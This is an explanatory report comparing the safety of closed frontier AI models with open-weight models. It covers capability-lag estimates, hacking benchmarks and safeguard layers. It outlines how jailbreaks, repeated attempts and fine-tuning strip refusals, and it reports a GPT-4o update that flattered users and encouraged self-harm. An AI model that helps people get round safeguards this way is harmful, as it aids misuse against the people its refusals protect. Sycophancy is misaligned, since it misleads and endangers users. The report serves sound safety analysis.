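# Does the safety gap between closed frontier models and open-weight models persist or close?

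## What counts as a safety gap between closed and open-weight models?

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Closed models are available only through a service that the developer or a partner runs, as with Claude or ChatGPT. The best closed models have generally been more capable than the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that their lead has averaged four months since January 2026. It is harder to say whether closed models also lead in safety, and whether that lead is shrinking, partly because writers use "safety gap" for several different quantities.

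### Weights, and what releasing them allows

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in that function that training gradually adjusts until the outputs become useful. The weights are stored in an ordinary computer file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models the company released in August 2025 has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gibibytes, and fits on a single specialised processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Both are small by the standards of late 2026. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some current open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones, such as Z.ai's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and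 DeepSeek's models, come from China.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without asking permission. They can also inspect the numbers it computes as it runs, or fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own examples. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training cost, and it is the source of many of the benefits and problems described below.

People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, requires developers of open source AI to release not only the parameters but also the training software and all the training data they can legally share. Most developers of downloadable models publish neither the software nor the data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example,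 because Meta restricts their use by licence and supplies code for running them but not for training them. The report also describes a range of release options, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and paid API access, to full publication of weights, data and code. Making the weights downloadable matters most for safeguards, because users can then run the model without going through the developer.

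### What defenders of open weights value

One argument for releasing weights is privacy, because a hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines sends no patient or client data to an outside company. Another is cost. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares prices on hacking exercises that both models in a pair solved every time. The closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so hosting a model privately might cost more or less.

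Adaptation is the benefit of open-weight models that is hardest for closed services to match. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, and warn that communities that can't afford to train their own models could otherwise miss out on AI's benefits. Some closed developers do sell fine-tuning, but on their own servers and terms. Independence from the provider also matters a lot in practice, because a provider may change or withdraw a closed model after a company has built a product on it, whereas a downloaded model stays the same.

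Some research is possible only with access to a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model that performed nearly as well as the best publicly available model at the time. Some of AISI's safety work also depends on open weights. People who study the risks of open-weight models therefore often benefit from them, which is one reason the debate is rarely a simple split between safety researchers and enthusiasts.

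### One request, two routes

Developers safeguard models at two levels. Model-level safeguards are in the weights. They include a learned tendency to refuse harmful requests, and gaps in knowledge that developers create by removing dangerous material from the training data. System-level safeguards, such as filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans, are part of the service around the model.

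Suppose someone asks a well-protected closed service for a working program that will break into a hospital's patient records. They first need an account, which may require payment details or proof of identity. A classifier, typically a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous content, screens the request and may block it before it reaches the main model. If the request gets through, the main model will probably refuse, because it was trained on many examples of refusing such requests. The person may then try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, for instance by putting the request in cipher or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. If that works, a second classifier may still block the answer. The company keeps logs, so it can ban someone after a run of suspicious attempts. Once its staff understand the jailbreak, they can change the filters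 or the model for every user at once. Services differ in how many of these protections they have, and determined attackers do get past them.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server has no account for the developer to close and leaves no log that the developer can read. There is also no classifier unless that person installs one. The model may still refuse, since refusal is in the weights, but nobody will notice if the person asks again. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, and AISI got round the refusals with a small number of repeat attempts. The person can also fine-tune the refusals away, and AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights.

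An older result suggests how much protection can depend on the outer layer. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, combined them at random with jailbreak instructions from a set of 2,232, and had another company's model grade the replies. With DeepSeek's external "risk control system", 4.3% of R1's replies to jailbreak attempts were unsafe. Without it, as in a copy that someone runs at home, 85.9% were. The protected version achieved its lower rate by rejecting 87.3% of the requests. In the same test, DeepSeek's V3 gave unsafe replies 2.3% of the time with the system and 36.4% without it, so R1's figures are a poor guide to the size of the difference for other models.

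A company that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model can add filters as a second layer of protection. OpenAI told businesses using its gpt-oss models that some of them would need to do this to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. It called its safety document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems. But these filters constrain only the customers of the company that installs them, and anyone can avoid them by downloading the weights and running the model directly.

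### Why nobody can recall a release

Casper and colleagues compare two events at OpenAI in 2025. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, which later reached over three million downloads a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made users switch to it.

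Sites that host code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take down an open-weight model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual misusers. Removal does little to stop a motivated person, who can use a saved copy or find one that somebody else has posted. Developers who have built on the original weights also inherit their weaknesses and may never install a fix.

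So the period before release is the developer's last chance to act on every copy. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

### Three gaps that share a name

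The first meaning of "safety gap" is the **release gap**, the difference in how well safeguards work in open-weight and closed models as their developers release them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

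The **removal gap** is a difference between two versions of a single model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define it (under the name "safety gap") as the difference in effective dangerous capabilities between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Ideally they would have measured this with realistic dangerous questions and expert answers, but they knew of no such test and saw risks in publishing one. They used a product instead:

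effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. A model scores zero if it always refuses or if it knows nothing. In the two model families tested, the removal gap grew with model size.

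The **practice gap** is the difference in how thoroughly developers test their models, whether they publish a safety framework (a document setting out which dangers they check for and what they will do if they find them), and how they decide on a release. The Next Web also notes, in the same article, that Z.ai published no such framework for GLM-5.2. The practice gap only loosely matches the divide between open and closed models. OpenAI develops both kinds, and before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, it fine-tuned a copy for harm, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it would become.

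Because the three gaps measure different things, one can narrow while another widens. For example, a hypothetical open-weight model might have 60% accuracy and comply with 60% of harmful requests as released and 95% after someone removes its safeguards, while a competing closed model complies with 2%. The open-weight model's developer then trains a successor that has the same accuracy but complies with only 5%.

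| | Old model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance as released | 60% | 5% |
| Release gap to the closed rival, in compliance | 58 points | 3 points |
| Effective dangerous capability as released | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Effective dangerous capability after stripping | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Removal gap | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The release gap has almost closed, but the removal gap has more than doubled. Ordinary users are better protected than before, while the figure for someone willing to strip the model's safeguards is still 0.57. A small removal gap is good news only if the stripped model is also harmless, since a model with no safeguards at all has a removal gap of zero. A stripped model can be harmless because it never had the dangerous knowledge or because its safeguards have high tamper resistance, meaning that they survive changes to the weights.

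In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, NIST, the US government's standards agency, considered the model's safeguards as released separately from whether users could remove them. It found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison, but might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

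The practice gap can also change separately. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1. The R1 paper now has a long appendix of them, including the jailbreak figures above. This is a useful improvement in reporting, but it did not change the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

### Capability lag and the preparation window

How much the safety gap matters depends on what open-weight models can do. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December 2026.

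The gap can also be measured in points on a test, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. If the best closed model improves by one point a month and open-weight models are eight months behind, the gap is eight points. If closed models speed up to three points a month the next year and the lag falls to four months, the gap grows to twelve points. If they instead slow to half a point a month and the lag grows to ten months, the gap shrinks to five points. For 2026, Epoch AI reports both an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points on its own index.

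Developers can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models. This remains an allegation, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Distillation requires access only to a model's answers, so a company can lose some of its lead this way even if its weights stay secret.

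The lag gives people who defend computer systems or plan for epidemics time to prepare after a dangerous capability appears in closed models and before it appears in open-weight ones, where the outer layer of safeguards is optional. AISI describes this window as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act first. It helps only those who have that access and use it. Defenders also cannot be sure how long the window will last, because a lag measured on past models cannot show how soon open-weight developers will match the latest advance in closed models.

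Once the window closes, a further release may add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss-120b. Even after fine-tuning for harm, the model did only slightly better on most biology tests than open models that were already available, and OpenAI concluded that releasing it would not significantly advance what open models could do in that field. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can each add little marginal risk but together increase risk substantially, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next.

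## How many months behind the closed frontier are open-weight models?

Estimates of the capability lag in 2026 range from about six weeks to about ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in method. Two analysts can measure the same model in the same month and get answers more than three months apart. Epoch AI's average of four months is near the middle, though its data would also support six or seven.

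### Putting different tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. No single benchmark covers several years of progress, because models from 2023 score close to zero on the tests that separate today's best models, and today's models get almost everything right on tests from 2023. And nobody runs every model on every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a statistical model that places each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same numerical scale.

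Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score rises with capability around that point. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Models well above 145.4 all score near 100% on both tests, and models well below it all score near zero, so within each group their scores barely differ.

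Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit a table of benchmark scores. It uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model gets an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%, so new open-weight models can go without one for a while. The method also assumes that one number can represent general ability, so a model that is excellent at code and poor at mathematics gets a score somewhere in between.

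### Three months, then four

Epoch AI has published two general estimates of the lag with this index. For the first, in October 2025, it compared the best closed and open-weight scores to date, starting in January 2023, and measured how much later open-weight models reached each score. The average lag was three months in the headline and 3.5 in the notes, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

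The second estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The four-month figure is the average time back to those dates. The corresponding score gap is 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard for open-weight models. Because benchmark results are noisy, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled results, and it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so under a rule like this Kimi K2.6 can count as having caught up with a model that is probably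 better. Requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher increases the average lag from four months to six.

A rough conversion of the 8-point gap into months gives a similar answer. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval, and the October analysis averaged over score levels while the May analysis averaged over days. Epoch AI thinks the 2026 estimates of the gap, in both time and points, may be too small, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models.

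Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes no newer general estimate as of the end of October 2026, so the four-month average predates Moonshot's two strongest releases, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The list does include a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and a separate figure for hacking, which the next section covers.

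### Counting the days for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Raschka extends the record to 3 December 2026 using a different index, the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as another estimate of general capability based on item response theory, the family of exam statistics that the ECI uses. The two indexes use different units, so their scores cannot be compared.

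Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to reach that level. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model was then Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi.

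Fable 5.2 increased the difference in points but not the lag, because Kimi's lag is still measured from Fable 5.1. Even a very large advance by a closed developer would not change the lag on the day it came out. The lag would grow only later, if open-weight developers took longer than usual to match the advance.

Kimi's lag also grew by 29 days without any change to the model, so the average lag depends on when it is measured. Suppose a developer releases a new open-weight model every 120 days, and each is 60 days behind at release. The average lag is 60 days on release days but 120 days over the whole year, because the lag grows from 60 to 180 days before the next release. Raschka's figures give the lag on release days, while Epoch AI's average for 2026 covers every day. A four-month average is therefore consistent with releases that were each two or three months behind.

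Raschka gives these release-day lags for major open-weight models:

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release | Closed model with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

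Raschka names the closed models in the last two rows. The other three are inferred by counting back the stated number of days from the release dates.

Amazon Ergo matters because it is American, although it scored 323, below Kimi, and so did not move the open-weight frontier. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, put the best Chinese open-weight models four to six months behind the closed frontier. They put the best American ones eight to nine months behind before Ergo and about six months behind after it. Users who won't run Chinese models, or aren't allowed to, therefore face a lag longer than the headline figures.

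For the same reason, the gap between Chinese and American models is a poor measure of the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That is about twice the average lag it finds for open-weight models over much the same years, partly because Meta's Llama models counted as open-weight but were American.

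### Public and private tests

The people who train models can read the questions in a public benchmark. The questions and answers may end up in the training data, which is called contamination. Developers can also build practice tasks that closely resemble the test without copying its questions. In either case, the score rises faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Keeping a benchmark's questions private is meant to prevent this.

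Around the middle of 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed frontier models across nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind across eight private ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model crossing a score threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it.

A US government evaluation found a similar split within a single model. CAISI (2026), the centre within NIST that tests AI models, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro shortly after its release in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, fixed before it saw any results, the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Five of the tests show where the difference comes from:

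| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on the public mathematics test and nearly matches it on the science questions, but scores 16 or 17 points lower on both tests whose questions are not public.

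Contamination is only one possible reason. All the strong models score near the maximum on the science and mathematics tests, so these tests would hide a real lead even if nobody had trained on them. PortBench's tasks, which involve rewriting a working program in another programming language, are also longer and more demanding than multiple-choice questions. The cause of the lag is similarly unclear in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. It found a lag of four months on Artificial Analysis' main index and up to eight months on time-horizon tests from the nonprofit METR, which measure how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. AISI suggests that developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or that open-weight models may really be weaker at long tasks.

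Private tests can err in the other direction. To keep their questions away from Chinese developers, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server lowers the score. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself on rented processors and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer, who could in principle learn from them and gain an advantage. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the difference between two months and eight.

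Open-weight models may be further behind on everyday work than on the general indexes. On a 60-task test of engineering judgement in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 32.2% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7%, although the two are level on the Progress Index. The test is small, and Surge AI sells training data to AI developers. Low scores are also not limited to open-weight models, since Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scores 16.1%. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report a similar mismatch at SemiAnalysis, the research company where they work. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

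### Three answers for Kimi K3

Even without private tests, the estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of index. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that it was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Raschka's estimate of 95 days, on the Progress Index, falls between the two.

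scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight. The ECI estimate included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. A company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably care more about the Intelligence Index, but the ECI is the better guide to general ability because it accounts for how hard each test is and nobody sets its weights by hand.

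The range from 4.4 to 5.3 months comes from another choice, which closed model to count from. Kimi K3's ECI score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March. The lag is 5.3 months if counted from GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.4 months if counted from GPT-5.4 Pro. Raschka's rule always counts from the first closed model at or above the score, which favours the open-weight side. When scaling01 instead fitted trend lines to the American and Chinese frontiers, the lag between them was 6.1 months.

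The lag also depends on whether the count ends when a model is announced or when its weights are released. Willison noted that on the day Kimi K3 was announced, people could use it only through Moonshot's website and paid API, with the weights promised by 27 July. Raschka's figure of 95 days fits a count that ends on 27 July, while a count that ends at the announcement would give 84. Kimi K3 was in effect a closed model for the 11 days in between, so the release of the weights is the better end point for questions about safeguards. If a developer holds back a finished model for safety testing, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, the lag gets longer even though the developer is no less capable.

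### Lag, waiting time and unreleased models

All the figures so far measure how long ago closed models first reached an open-weight model's level of performance. People preparing for a dangerous capability need to know how long it will be until anyone can download the equivalent of a current closed model. The two lags can differ widely.

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. None of the earlier open-weight models in Raschka's list reached its score, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it on 4 November, 148 days later. Kimi's own lag was then only 64 days, because it had also passed several newer and slightly better closed models and matched Fable 5.1. Anyone who took 64 days as the preparation window would have underestimated the time available after Fable 5 by more than half.

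The lag also depends on the choice of starting date. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners on 7 April 2026, and its employees had access to a version from 24 February. Scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161, against 160 for Fable 5. If the two are roughly equal, Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up 148 days after Fable 5's public release, 211 days after the launch of Mythos Preview and 253 days after the first known internal use, a range from under five months to more than eight.

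The longest of these figures shows how long a capability can exist before it becomes freely available, but it overstates how far Moonshot trails Anthropic, because Moonshot also has its models for some time before releasing them. Release delays are not new. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they put the equivalent delay for Mythos and Fable at no more than 114 days. If closed developers have not become slower to release their models, release delays cannot explain why open-weight models seem to catch up faster now than in 2023.

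### From 2023 to December 2026

Most sources agree that the lag fell between early 2023 and the summer of 2024. GPT-4 kept its lead on the ECI for more than a year, but Llama 3.1 405B had caught up by July 2024. On the Progress Index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind. Then OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the closed frontier moved ahead again.

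Accounts of what followed contradict each other. On the 17 public and private benchmarks described above, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the lag instead peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The best open-weight model as of June 2026, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind. In the same analysis, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI placed eight months behind, was 2.2 months behind at its release.

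Much of the conflict is about DeepSeek-V3 rather than recent models. To get one consistent scale, yaroslavvb applied the 2026 version of the Intelligence Index to every model since 2023. Its tests are hard enough for today's models, so the older ones all score near the bottom, and yaroslavvb warns that their order there is noisy. The index places DeepSeek-V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, DeepSeek-V3 scores above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and below only the reasoning models and a few other releases from that autumn. The lag is then about three and a half months, counted from the first reasoning model. An index that covers several years and includes older, easier tests should be more reliable for 2024, so the peak of 9.8 months is probably an artefact.

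It is also doubtful that open-weight models had almost caught up in January 2025. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, longer than that of Llama 3.1 405B before it or either Kimi model after it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 never matched OpenAI's o1 on WeirdML, and that no other open-weight model had done so 11 months after the first o1 release. Because R1 was the first strong open-weight reasoning model, it seemed closer to the frontier than some tests showed it to be.

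Cloutier and colleagues see cycles instead of a single trend. They divide the period into three eras, early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and use different benchmarks for each. Each era begins when a closed developer makes a jump in capability, which others then work out how to copy. The paper concludes that the time needed to match an era's first closed model has halved with each era. It took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agent era, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5.

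The cycles fit the record well, but the halving of the lag is less certain. It rests on three cases and on treating Opus 4.5 as the model that opened the agent era. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it, a reduction of less than a third from 8.5 months. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current frontier, which has advanced by then.

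The evidence suggests that the lag fell from more than a year in 2023 to a few months by mid-2024, then moved without a clear direction for two and a half years. Since mid-2024, it has mostly stayed between two and six months on general indexes, while private tests have more often shown about eight. AISI also found that the gap narrowed steadily until January 2025, after which its results depended on the measure. Straight-line projections have been inaccurate. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka counted a lag of 93 days on that date. The shortest release-day lag Raschka lists is 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, only a week shorter than Llama 3.1 405B's more than two years earlier.

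## Is the lag different for hacking and biology?

Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, which is close to the general lag or slightly longer. The lag is shorter on self-contained tasks than on attacks that run for many hours across a network. There are too few measurements in biology to estimate the lag.

### The UK institute's July study

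AISI published its first public estimate of the cyber lag in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each of which seemed like it might be the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

One part of the study tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). AISI sorts these tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

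GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty, though only eight tasks were expert-level. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks and let the models read and write 20 times as much text on each, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

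The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with built-in weaknesses. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each.

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even at release. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test is therefore more than seven months.

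AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag on short tasks has clearly fallen since then. The evidence of a drop is weaker for long attacks, because a lag of almost seven months is within the 2025 range.

The open-weight models were cheaper on the long attack as well as on the short tasks. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would buy about 70 DeepSeek runs, but extra runs only help if the model sometimes gets past the point where it usually stalls.

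AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. It treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

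A more serious limit is that AISI's July result cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI itself gave this warning, and the jumps were among the largest it had recorded. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on a set of cyber benchmarks, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. Open-weight models that were four months behind that trend and kept improving at the old pace would need about eleven months to reach Mythos Preview's level.

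### How soon open-weight models followed the April jump

Within weeks, on 23 July, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack in one run out of ten. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven runs out of ten.

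Kimi K3 did worse on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and an automatic grader runs it to see how much control it gains. At the top level, the attacker can run any code they choose. The leading closed models reached this level on about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

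The joint assessment does not estimate the lag in months, and it used only a small set of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. It does show that in July the best open-weight model was still well short of the level that exploit development had jumped to in April.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, letting it practise in controlled environments, Axios reported when the model launched in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has no commercial reason to flatter its model,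 although the result does support Anthropic's warnings about how quickly such abilities spread.

Closed models had improved in the meantime, according to Z.ai's own figures. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Together, these results suggest that an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits about five months after Mythos Preview's launch, rather than the eleven months that the old pace implied.

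Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, goes further, judging that GLM-5.3 has reached Mythos Preview's level "by all measures". The evidence for this is good on exploits but thinner on complete attacks. AsiaOne reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, and GPT-6 Astra is a later model than Mythos Preview, so the comparison shows that GLM-5.3 is far behind the current frontier, but not whether it has caught up with the frontier of April.

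### Did the lag widen after July?

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of a longer lag than AISI's four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on the Cyber ECI, a hacking version of Epoch AI's general index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

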